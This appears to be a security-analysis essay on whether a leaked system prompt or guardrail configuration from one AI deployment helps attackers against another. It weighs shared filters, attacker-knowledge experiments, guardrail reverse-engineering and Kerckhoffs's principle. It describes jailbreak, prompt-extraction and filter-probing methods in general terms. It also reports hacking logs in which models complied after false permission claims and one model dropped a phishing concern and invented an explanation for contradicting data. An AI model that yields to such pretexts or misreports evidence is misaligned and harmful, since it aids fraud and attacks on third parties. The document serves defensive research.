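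Two products can also have different versions of the filter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Fable through their clouds. Anthropic notes that when it updated Fable's biology filter on August 6, 2026, the new version went first to its own apps and platform, with the other companies' clouds to follow. For some time, the same model was available behind both an older and a newer filter, so an observation from a cloud still on the old filter could have been wrong about Anthropic's own apps.

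### Filters that many companies can use

Cloud companies also sell filtering as a separate service, which customers can add to any safeguards from the model's developer. In 2025, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails let a customer define one policy and attach it to requests for different models. The policy could include harm categories with adjustable filter strength, forbidden topics, blocked words and rules about personal data. A separate function checked text without calling any model on Amazon's service, so the same policy could also cover a model running elsewhere.

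Google Cloud's Model Armor uses reusable templates in a similar way, and an organisation can set a minimum level of protection for its projects. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text for severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The customer chooses the severity at which its software blocks text.

When a company uses one of these services to attach a single policy to ten assistants, all ten have the same forbidden topics and thresholds, so a leak of that policy from any of them describes the rest. Two unrelated customers share much less. If a bank and a games studio both buy the service and the bank forbids investment advice, the studio's settings would reveal nothing about that rule. They would reveal the vendor's general harm categories, which the vendor already documents. Both customers use the vendor's underlying filter models, so a blind spot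 in those models could affect both, even if neither customer leaked anything. They would also have the same settings if both had kept the defaults, but there seems to be no public count of how many customers do.

Open-weight guard models can spread even further, because anyone can download and run them. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma family. Llama Guard is a language model that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe and names any categories it violates. Its list of categories is part of its input, so two developers can run identical weights with different lists. Deployments of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can differ more, because each developer supplies the whole policy.

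Anyone can learn the contents of such a filter without a leak. A leak could show that a particular product uses the filter, and which version, along with the operator's own policy and threshold. Only the choice of filter and version would be likely to reveal much about another company's product, and only if that company had made the same choice. Developers can also train a downloaded copy further on their own data, which makes the public weights only an approximate guide to the filter in use.

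### One model behind different safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest documented case of deployments sharing a model. Anthropic calls them "two configurations" of one model in their joint system card. Its launch post says that more than 95% of Fable sessions trigger no redirection, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos.

Because the weights are the same, the refusals the model learned in training should be much the same in both products, allowing for differences in their prompts. Access to Mythos 5 would also show what Fable's model can do in the areas Fable's filters cover. But a Mythos user with the cybersecurity filters lifted would have to observe Fable itself to learn what triggers those filters there.

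Safeguards also vary between deployments of Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its existing security partners. It also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. A leak from a biologist's deployment might therefore describe cybersecurity filters that also protect Fable, while a leak from a security partner's deployment could not. Some protections cover every version. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this class, including traffic through other companies' clouds, to be retained for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests.

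According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Someone who knew only Fable 5's policy would have predicted most of Fable 5.1's correctly, but would have wrongly expected it to block this common task in security work.

A company's own chat app and its API can differ in the same way. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the chat app's prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. Anyone who extracted the chat prompt would have seen safety instructions that the API deployment lacked, and could easily have overestimated how much protection the two shared.

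### When one product's prompt describes another's protection

A copy of the Opus 5 prompt that someone posted in July 2026 reportedly has a section on how Anthropic redirects requests from Fable. This would be a more direct way to learn about one product from another than any described so far, since the Opus 5 prompt would describe Fable's defence even if Opus 5 did not use it.

Anthropic publishes such a section in the July 24 entry and both later ones. It prepares Opus 5 for users who chose Fable and may be confused to get an answer from a different model, using a passage quoted from Fable's launch post. A reader learns that redirection exists, that it applies to some topics, and that it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The section doesn't list the topics or give the filters' policies or thresholds. On redirection, the Opus 5 prompt was a poorer source than the launch post,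 which Anthropic had published six weeks earlier, on June 9. The post included the same information and also named the topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs.

It was also less accurate. The launch post names Opus 4.8 as the model that answers redirected requests, but the prompt's quotation of it names Opus 5. Opus 5 does now receive biology requests from Fable, but offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity is the only risk the quoted passage mentions, so a reader could easily conclude that those requests go to Opus 5. The 5% figure also dates from June. At the end of that month Anthropic introduced a new cybersecurity filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), and the biology update followed in August. The prompt's November entry still gives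 the June figure and calls the redirection "very recent".

Another passage shows how little one can infer from small changes in a prompt. In October, the Opus 5 prompt described Fable 5.1 as having extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, compared with Mythos 5.1. In November, the corresponding sentence about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 no longer mentioned AI research, although Anthropic's support page still lists a filter for that area on all three Fable models. Mythos 5.2 may now have the filter too, so that it no longer counts as extra, or Anthropic may simply have shortened the sentence.

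The Opus 5 prompt matters to Fable's defence however well or badly it describes Fable. When the chat app redirects a Fable user's biology question, it runs the question again on Opus 5. Opus 5 presumably has its usual prompt at that point, because the section for confused users would make little sense otherwise. Its instructions are therefore in effect one of Fable's layers of defence for redirected requests. Someone who knows them knows which written rules will apply after Fable's filter has stopped a question, though at that stage the rules protect a less capable model.

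### Copying and convergence

Suppose two companies' leaked prompts both forbid help with malware and tell the model to be honest. One company may have copied the other, or both may have written down what nearly everyone in the industry thinks. Bayes' rule shows what evidence *E* would separate these explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied}\mid E)}{P(\text{separate}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{copied})}{P(E\mid \text{separate})} \times \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{separate})}.$$

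If 90% of independently written prompts would forbid malware (an invented figure), finding the rule in both prompts multiplies the odds of copying by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A long identical sentence is much stronger evidence of copying, because two writers would hardly ever produce it independently.

Shared oddities are even better evidence of a common origin. Opus 5's July prompt and Fable 5.1's September prompt both use the spelling "judgement" in a sentence about treating users kindly, while Opus 5's October prompt has "judgment". Nobody doubts that these prompts have a common origin, but this kind of detail would reveal one. The altered quotation could do the same across companies. If another company's prompt contains Anthropic's launch passage with Opus 5 in place of Opus 4.8, its writer probably took it from the Opus 5 prompt rather than the launch post.

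Similar rules can arise without copying when companies face the same pressures. Willison notes that the song-lyrics rules appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubts that this was a coincidence. Such a lawsuit could lead other AI companies to write similar rules in their own words. Companies also develop standards together. After Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Anthropic, the draft scores how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale may lead companies to fix the same kinds of failure first, even if their filters and prompts differ.

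Training is a third possibility, and it could make models seem to share a prompt when they don't. A model that learned from another assistant's outputs might describe its principles in that assistant's words, even if its own prompt contained nothing similar. Zheng and colleagues note that extracted prompts can also expose orders of priority, exceptions to safety rules and rules of thumb for refusing. A match in such details would be better evidence of a shared prompt than a match in general principles.

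A leak from deployment A can correctly describe a rule in deployment B even if B's operator wrote the same rule independently. But copied text tends to carry over the original's gaps and mistakes, whereas separately written rules are likely to agree on obvious cases and differ on borderline ones. If the rules agree because they both follow public norms, an attacker could have guessed them without a leak.

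### How much anyone can measure

The public record of Anthropic's chat prompts is fairly good. Willison's collection of the published prompts tracks changes between versions, so anyone can count the rules two models share. It can't include the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because Anthropic doesn't publish them. Parts of the chat prompt are missing too. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned, and got back detailed rules for it. According to the reply, those rules came from extra blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own prompt may be inaccurate, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that some chats use unpublished versions.

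A leak reported in November suggests that the unpublished part could be very large. According to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, a well-known jailbreaker posted a 953,659-character prompt for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's published version has 31,881 characters, about 3.3% of that. Tool definitions and built-in task guides make up most of the difference. Core behaviour, memory and safety rules account for about 196,000 characters, about six times the length of the whole published prompt.

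The article treats the long text as the complete version of the short one. But it reports that the leak came from Claude Code, which has its own prompt, so the comparison may be between two deployments. If so, the 3.3% does not measure how much of the chat prompt Anthropic withholds. Counting how many safety rules in the long text also appear in the published one would be a better test of sharing, but the article doesn't include that count.

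There is much less evidence about whether deployments share guardrails outside the prompts. Anthropic's pages list the categories its filters cover and describe some filters as similar, but they don't give thresholds or identify which products run the same filter model. Companies that buy filtering from a vendor have little reason to announce their settings. The evidence for sharing is therefore strongest for Anthropic's published chat prompts, which an attacker can read without a leak.

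## What knowing a defence is worth to an attacker

Suppose A has leaked a safety rule and B uses the same one. The leak matters to B only if knowing the rule helps an attacker get past B's defences, or get past them sooner. That help is the difference between two success rates:

$$\Delta_k = P(\text{success}\mid k, n) - P(\text{success}\mid \text{no knowledge}, n),$$

where *k* is what the attacker knows and *n* is the number of attempts. A fair comparison needs equally skilled attackers with equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise the difference may come from talent or persistence. Most published experiments weren't designed to make this comparison, so they give only a rough idea of Δ.

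### Four levels of knowledge

An attacker can know a defence in more or less detail. One such defence is the invented rule from earlier, under which an assistant doesn't recommend doses and refers the user to a pharmacist.

| What the attacker knows | In the example |
|---|---|
| That a defence exists | Something stops questions about doses |
| Which defence it is | The product runs a particular filter model |
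| Its written rules | The sentence in the prompt, or the policy the filter reads |
| Its full parameters | The filter's weights and threshold |

A leaked system prompt usually gives the attacker the written rules of one layer of defence and perhaps a hint that other layers exist. A filter's full parameters are worth much more, because the attacker can run a copy and see how it scores any text without the operator noticing. An attacker who learns the name of an open-weight filter can download most of its parameters, but the name of a company's private filter reveals far less.

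An attacker gains little from reading rules they could have guessed. Zheng and colleagues analysed 46 extracted prompts, including the five from Claude Code, and found that 96% mentioned avoiding harm and 83% prohibited help with illegal activity. Some of these may be self-descriptions from training rather than actual prompts. Only 46% ruled out malware or cyberattacks, but an attacker can't conclude that the other products will write malware, because a filter or the model's training may still prevent it.

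A leak's value to an attacker can depend on which rules it contains. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter model at Uber that can serve many customer-facing agents. Each agent has its own list of permitted requests, and all share a central blocklist of known attack patterns. An attacker who obtained the blocklist would therefore know part of every agent's defence, whereas a list of permitted requests would describe only one agent's.

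In the team's benchmark, a filter with only a blocklist caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job. A filter with only a refined list of permitted requests caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of those harmless requests. The blocklist, which is the kind of rule that deployments share, was therefore weaker, though the benchmark's blocklist may differ from Uber's own. The list of permitted requests is also easier to guess, at least in outline, since a travel assistant's list will obviously include flights and hotels. Pal and colleagues assume that attackers know what an agent is for but haven't seen its prompt.

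### An experiment with 181 image classifiers

The most detailed evidence on the value of knowing that a defence exists comes from image recognition. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The attacker can't query the target classifier beforehand, so they prepare the altered image on a stand-in model and then submit it to the target.

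Some developers defend their classifiers against such changes, for example by training them on altered images. Fenaux and colleagues asked whether an attacker does better when the stand-in and the target are both defended or both undefended. They collected 190 models, dropped nine that didn't work with at least one of the attacks, and used 18 of the rest as stand-ins and 163 as targets. The models classified images from either CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in 10 categories, or ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories.

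The team ran nine published attacks and measured accuracy loss, meaning the rise in the share of images that the target mislabelled. These are the averages over the nine attacks, in percentage points:

| Target | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

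Against defended CIFAR-10 models, switching to a defended stand-in raised the loss from 2.5 to 8.1 points. The gain varied a lot between attacks. With the best of three defended stand-ins, the loss from the VNI-FGSM attack rose from 3.4 to 17.2 points. On ImageNet, two of the weakest attacks did slightly worse with a defended stand-in.

The stand-in didn't need the same defence as the target. Fenaux and colleagues also tried ten defended stand-ins of varying strength on CIFAR-10 and found no clear link between a stand-in's robustness and how well attacks prepared on it worked on other models. So most of the benefit came from knowing that the target had a defence at all.

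Attackers lost much more by being wrong about a defence than they gained by being right. Preparing for a defended CIFAR-10 model but meeting an undefended one reduced the attack's effect by 52 points, while correctly preparing for a defended one increased it by 5.6. The same loss could happen to someone who relies on an old leak, or on a leak from a product with a different configuration.

### Why the same knowledge was worth under half a point

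Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to ask what an attacker gains from being told whether the target is defended. They compared two games. In one, attacker and defender choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. In the other, the defender chooses openly and the attacker responds. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target mislabels this percentage of images (including those it would get wrong without an attack):

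| Attacker's stand-in | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

When the choices are hidden, the defender does best by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. This is because an attacker who expects a defence will usually prepare on a defended stand-in, and an undefended target mislabels slightly fewer images under that attack than a defended one (34.84% against 36.41%). The attacker does best by using a defended stand-in 94.72% of the time. With these strategies, the target mislabels 36.07% of images on average, and neither side can improve its result by changing strategy alone.

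If the defender has to choose openly, the best choice is always to defend, and the target mislabels 36.41%. Openness therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 points. It raised the rate for five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet, by an average of 0.46 and 0.33 points respectively. Averaged over all nine attacks, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, openness made no difference on CIFAR-10 and added 0.18 points on ImageNet.

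These small numbers are compatible with the jump from 2.5 to 8.1 points. The jump is the gain from guessing correctly rather than incorrectly, while the games measure the gain from being certain rather than making a good guess. A sensible attacker can guess well here without a leak, because leaving a model undefended is disastrous if the attacker expects it, so the defender rarely does it.

The game with open choices also differs from a leak in one important way, because the defender knows that the attacker will see the choice and can adjust to that. A company may not know that its configuration has leaked. Suppose the ImageNet defender keeps using an undefended model 21.53% of the time while the attacker secretly learns each choice. The attacker can then match it every time, and the expected share of mislabelled images is

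$$0.2153 \times 58.16 + 0.7847 \times 36.41 \approx 41.1\%.$$

That is 5 points higher than in the game with hidden choices, an increase about 15 times what the defender loses through openness. The result depends on the defender using an undefended model a fifth of the time, which a company with a valuable product would be unlikely to do. But it shows that a leak can help an attacker more when the defender doesn't know about it.

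### From images to language models

These numbers may not carry over to chatbots and agents, mainly because attackers already assume that a major AI product has safeguards, so learning that they exist barely helps. A leaked prompt would give an attacker written rules, and Fenaux and colleagues didn't test how much those help.

The image attacker also gets no feedback before submitting the altered image, while someone attacking a chatbot can usually try again and learn from the replies. The image models were easy to imitate because the stand-in and target did the same task with the same categories, typically after training on the same public images. There may be no public model that similar to a company's private filter. And an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to whether an attacker can get the single harmful answer they need.

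Some experiments with language models come closer to testing knowledge of written rules. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), a language model reports the verdict of a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, while an attacker plants text meant to make the model report the opposite. A system prompt that told the model to distrust such text cut the attack's success rate by 47 points, from 61% to 14%. Against an attack written in anticipation of that defence, the reduction was only 21 points, less than half as much. An attacker might anticipate such a prompt without a leak, though, because telling a model to distrust outside text is a common precaution.

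*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for medical systems in which several AI agents work together. The researchers used their knowledge of the defence to design three attacks, one against each of its steps. These attacks reached their target in 19% to 52% of cases without the defence and 3% to 14% with it. Another attack used no knowledge of the defence but adjusted after each of the system's answers. It succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases without the defence and 27% to 35% with it.

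The results show that a defence can still stop most attacks designed specifically against it, and that an attacker can do considerable damage without knowing how the defence works. They don't show whether feedback is more useful than knowledge, because the attacker with feedback could also try repeatedly, needed only one success, and was already more effective when there was no defence. A fair test would give the same attacker feedback both with and without knowledge of the defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that an adaptive attacker using feedback over hundreds of rounds broke every defence that relied on the model to protect its own secrets.

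An attacker may also be able to learn about a defence without a leak. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) could often identify which open-source guardrail an AI agent was using by observing its behaviour. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) imitated the filtering decisions of three commercial systems with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API fees. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack prepared without access to the target's defences succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 71% for a different attack that used feedback from the target.

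These findings lower the value of a leak, because a leak is worth only what it adds to what the attacker could have learned anyway. If $85 buys a good imitation of a filter, a leaked description of that filter may save the attacker little more than $85 and some time. A leak could still help the attacker avoid detection, because probing B takes many queries, which B's account-level checks may flag, while a leak from A requires no contact with B.

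### Attackers who didn't need the rules

Perhaps the strongest objection to the whole argument is that real attackers rarely need to know a product's configuration. The best evidence for it is *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), an analysis by Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco. Talos studied prompt logs and other files from people who had used AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

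Talos found that, most of the time, users claimed to have permission and the model complied. Other users described their work as a security exercise, or divided it so that no single request looked alarming. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks, and none of the approaches it did find requires a copy of the system prompt or the filter's policy.

One user asked for software to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built the basic tool, then began to object as the real purpose became clearer. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Another user was building a bulk-mail system to contact tens of millions of people. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but withdrew that assessment when the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers. It also invented an explanation for data that contradicted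 the claim.

The safeguards had some effect. In one case a model refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. The same user had more success in other conversations by claiming to own the system. Another user switched from a model that refused to an "uncensored" one without those restrictions. Someone who can switch like this has little reason to study the stricter model's rules.

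Still, these cases don't show that configurations are worthless to attackers. Much of the activity was in cybersecurity, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target, which a model can't easily check. A false claim of permission would be less useful against a filter that blocks a topic regardless of who asks. The sample also favours people careless enough to expose their logs, although some of them were highly skilled. Prompt logs can't show what a user had read beforehand.

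The objection also applies better to weak defences than to strong ones. If a plain request with a false excuse works most of the time, knowing the rules can add little. The argument about leaks concerns B, the better-defended product, where plain requests usually fail, so knowing the rules could help more. B may also offer abilities that an uncensored model lacks.

Attackers' methods may be changing. The security company Bitsight studied forums, code repositories and Telegram channels from July 2025 to July 2026 and found users moving beyond copied prompts to automatic retries, repeatable workflows and tests across several models. Someone who already tests several models might make better use of a leak than the people in Talos' cases. Still, Bitsight's findings are evidence of trial and error more than of stolen configurations.

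### The missing test

There seems to be no published controlled test of how much a configuration taken from one deployment helps in attacking another. Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, and argue that a recovered prompt can help attackers design targeted attacks. That is plausible, but their experiments measured extraction, not the attacks that might follow.

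A convincing test would give three groups of attackers the same number of attempts per person against B. One group would have no configuration, one would have A's, and one would have B's own. The difference in success between the first and third groups would show how much knowing the configuration helps at best, and the second group's result would show how much of that benefit carries over from A to B. A sensible addition would be a fourth group with a plausible but false configuration, since any detailed text might give attackers ideas. A company like Uber, with a shared blocklist and separate rules for each agent, could run this test internally.

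### How sharing changes the risk: an invented example

The following numbers are all invented. A company has a flagship product and two sister products. The flagship reveals its configuration with probability 0.05, and the sisters reveal theirs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, all independently. The sisters use one configuration, and there is a 0.8 chance that it also applies to the flagship. The chance that at least one sister leaks is

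$$1 - (1-0.3)(1-0.9) = 0.93.$$

The chance that a sister leaks *and* the configuration applies to the flagship is 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744. Adding the possibility that the flagship leaks by itself gives

$$K = 1 - (1-0.05)(1-0.744) \approx 0.76.$$

So sharing raises the chance that an attacker knows the flagship's configuration from 0.05 to about 0.76. (If the 0.8 applied to each sister separately, so that one could match the flagship while the other didn't, *K* would be about 0.80.)

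Now suppose that knowing the configuration raises an attack's success rate against the flagship from 2% to 5%, so that Δ is 3 points. The expected increase is *K* × Δ. Without sharing, that is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points, and with sharing it is about 2.3 points. Changing which products share shows where the risk comes from:

| Who shares the flagship's configuration | Chance it is known | Expected increase (points) |
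|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Only the sister that leaks with probability 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Only the sister that leaks with probability 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| Both sisters | 0.76 | 2.27 |
| Both sisters, and the flagship itself never leaks | 0.74 | 2.23 |

Nearly all of the risk comes from the leakiest deployment. Preventing every leak from the flagship would reduce the expected increase by only 0.04 points, while giving the leakiest sister deployment a different configuration would reduce it by more than 1.4.

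A rise in the success rate from 2% to 5% per attempt makes a larger difference over several attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 40% chance at the higher one. With 200 attempts, the chances are 98% and nearly 100%, so knowing the rules hardly changes whether the attacker eventually succeeds. It mainly saves time, cutting the average wait for a first success from 50 attempts to 20. Knowing the rules is therefore worth more against a product that quickly suspends suspicious accounts than against one that allows unlimited attempts.

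The result depends directly on the 3-point gain, which the missing test would measure. If knowing the configuration adds nothing, the success rate stays at 2% and sharing it adds no risk, even if both sister deployments leak every time.

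## Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Knowing B's rules may help an attacker without putting B in much danger. The last premise, reliance, is that B was safe only because attackers didn't know those rules. Nineteenth-century armies faced a similar problem when deciding how much of a cipher needed to stay secret.

### From codebooks to open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use indefinitely. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that officers must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs objected to relying on secret tables, code dictionaries and machines, but the key itself could stay secret.

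His reason was that too many people had to share the secret. If every officer carried the same dictionary, the army could lose it in any engagement one of them fought. He also mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. AI products raise much the same worry, since a leak from any one deployment could expose the safety prompts and guardrails that others share.

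The mathematician Claude Shannon built this idea into his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used" and lacks only the key. Real enemies often know less, but Shannon considered the assumption safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because an enemy will probably discover the system. He also noted that uncertainty about the system can be counted as part of the key. Counted this way, a secret design may add little security. For example, if the enemy can't tell which of three equally likely ciphers an army uses, there are at most three times as many possibilities to try, which adds about 1.6 bits to the key.

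In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to computers as "open design", which holds that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. They thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. In *Principles* (2017), a lecture for a computer security course, Levchenko still teaches the idea from a scan of their original page.

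Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system stay secure if its design gets out, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the design. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on the hiding. A company could therefore follow the principle and still keep its whole configuration private, though its reasons for doing so have to be weighed separately.

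### Why it works for a cipher

Suppose that a general wants to send the order HOLD. Sender and receiver have agreed on four random numbers from 0 to 25, here 10, 2, 19 and 6. The sender moves each letter that many places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z:

$$c_i = (m_i + k_i) \bmod 26,$$

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the position of a letter in the message (counting A as 0), *k*<sub>i</sub> is the key number and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the position of the enciphered letter. HOLD becomes RQEJ. An enemy who intercepts RQEJ and knows the method exactly still can't read it, because the key 5, 2, 9, 5 would have turned MOVE into the same four letters. There are 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possible keys, and every four-letter message fits exactly one of them. As long as the officers use a key only once, the enemy learns nothing except the length of the order.

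That key is as long as the message, which is inconvenient, so modern ciphers use one short key for a great deal of text. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose design is public, accepts keys as short as 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys of that length, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take around 10<sup>19</sup> years. An attacker needs a much better method than guessing, and anyone can study the design to look for one. The US National Security Agency resisted open designs for decades but now uses AES for classified information, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*.

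The key is small, so its owner can guard it, and random, so an enemy can't work it out from the owner's habits. It is easy to replace after a leak without changing the cipher. It can also be different for each user, so two banks can use the same cipher, and a leak of one bank's key reveals nothing about the other's messages. Sharing a design is harmless under these conditions. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that the key be replaceable.

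A key doesn't make a weak cipher strong, though. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> keys, yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to determine the message, because English is so repetitive. He also observed that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since the enemy knows everything the intended reader knows.

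### Looking for the key in a language-model defence

If B's filters and instructions correspond to the cipher, some other part of the defence has to be the key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) proposed two conditions for any secret in a machine-learning defence: the defender must be able to replace it efficiently, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. The table compares five candidates for the key with the four properties of a cipher key.

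| Candidate | Small | Random | Easy to replace | Different for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Often not | No | Wording yes, policy no | Rarely |
| Filter threshold | Yes | No | Only within a narrow range | Possible |
| Model weights | No | Partly | No | No |
| Randomness added at run time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credential that proves the user's identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

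The prompt's wording is a poor key. An operator can rewrite a leaked prompt in an afternoon, but the new version will usually express the same policy, so an attacker who has read the old one will know most of what matters. The prompt is also part of the model's input, so users can often extract it.

Even a real password is a bad defence if it is kept in the prompt. Suppose the prompt tells an assistant to discuss an unreleased product only with people who supply a random 16-character password. The password has all four properties, but the model may repeat it, as 296 models did in the test by Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini. The model may also discuss the product with someone who never supplies the password, since the rule is only an instruction that a persuasive user can get it to ignore. Persuasion can't make a cipher decrypt a message without the key. The password would work properly if an ordinary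 program checked it and gave the model no information about the product until it matched. Deep and colleagues recommend putting security boundaries in the application's code in this way, because the model is the component under attack.

A filter's threshold is certainly a small key. If operators set thresholds to the nearest hundredth, there are 101 possible values between 0 and 1, equivalent to less than seven bits. Most of those values would make the product useless, because the filter would block nearly everything or nearly nothing. An attacker may not need to know the value, because a harmful request that the filter scores at 0.02 will get past any threshold an operator is likely to choose.

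Companies guard model weights closely, but the weights are enormous, every user of a deployment depends on the same set, and replacing them means training again. Researchers have tried to give image classifiers something closer to a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a classifier that transforms its input with a secret key, the only part of the algorithm an attacker is assumed not to know. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a method that also transforms each image with a key, just before the model receives it, but changing the key requires retraining the model.

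*Sitatapatra* (2019) is the closest of these to the problem of shared configurations. It builds different keys into different copies of an image model, so that an altered image that fools one copy won't fool a copy with another key. Someone who can observe a copy's inputs and outputs can still find images that fool it, but the damage is limited to that copy. That would be valuable for A and B, where the fear is that an attack that works on one will also work on the other. The researchers thought it impractical to give a separate key to every unit of a product that sells for a few dollars. Large AI products are run centrally and might not have this difficulty, but a language-model version would also have to stop attacks written in ordinary language, which tend to work on many models.

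**Randomness at run time** looks much better. For example, a filter might examine a randomly chosen set of passages from each reply. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, as long as the attacker is assumed to know how the system generates it. They reject a single random vector that a defence adds to every output, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

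But Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible. Some invented numbers show how it can help a persistent attacker. Suppose that a request gets past a filter on 5% of its random draws. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is 64% after 20 attempts and 95% after 60. A filter without randomness that blocked the request once would block it every time. Guessing a cipher key at random has the same formula, but with a chance per attempt so small that retrying is pointless. So a filter's randomness can have every property in the table and still not do a key's work, because a large share of the draws may let the attacker through.

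**A verified identity** comes closest to a key. The password or token that proves it can be secret, even though the name isn't. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authentication (checking who makes a request) from authorisation (granting that person access). A company can do both outside the model, as Anthropic does when it limits Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations. Knowing exactly how the check works doesn't give an outsider a valid credential.

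A filter has to judge what someone is asking for, but a credential shows only who they are. A verified biologist can still misuse a model, and an honest employee can ask an agent to summarise a web page in which a stranger has planted instructions. Most chat products are also meant for the general public, so an attacker can open an account.

This last difficulty is the main reason the comparison with ciphers fails. A cipher protects people who have a key from people who don't. A public chatbot has to serve a chemistry student and refuse a poisoner, even though both have the same access and may ask the same question. The operator has no secret that it could give to the student and withhold from the poisoner.

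### Public prompts and public filters

Some operators, such as Anthropic, publish a prompt but keep details of the filter private. Leaking a published prompt can do no further harm. Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. Publishing the prompt leaves one fewer secret, but the private filter is still not a key, because it may protect millions of users at once, replacing it takes work, and an attacker can learn its behaviour by watching what it blocks, as Yao and colleagues did with commercial filters.

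When a guard model has open weights, an attacker can download the filter. The operator may keep its policy and threshold private, but neither works well as a secret key. The filter is then like Shannon's system with only one key, because the attacker has everything the defender has.

A filter can still be useful without a key. A cipher needs one because it has to keep a message from people who know the method. A filter has to sort requests correctly, and if it made no mistakes it would need no secret, because even an attacker with its weights would find no way through. The missing key matters because filters do make mistakes, and someone who has the filter can look for them in private.

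### Is any defence strong enough to be known?

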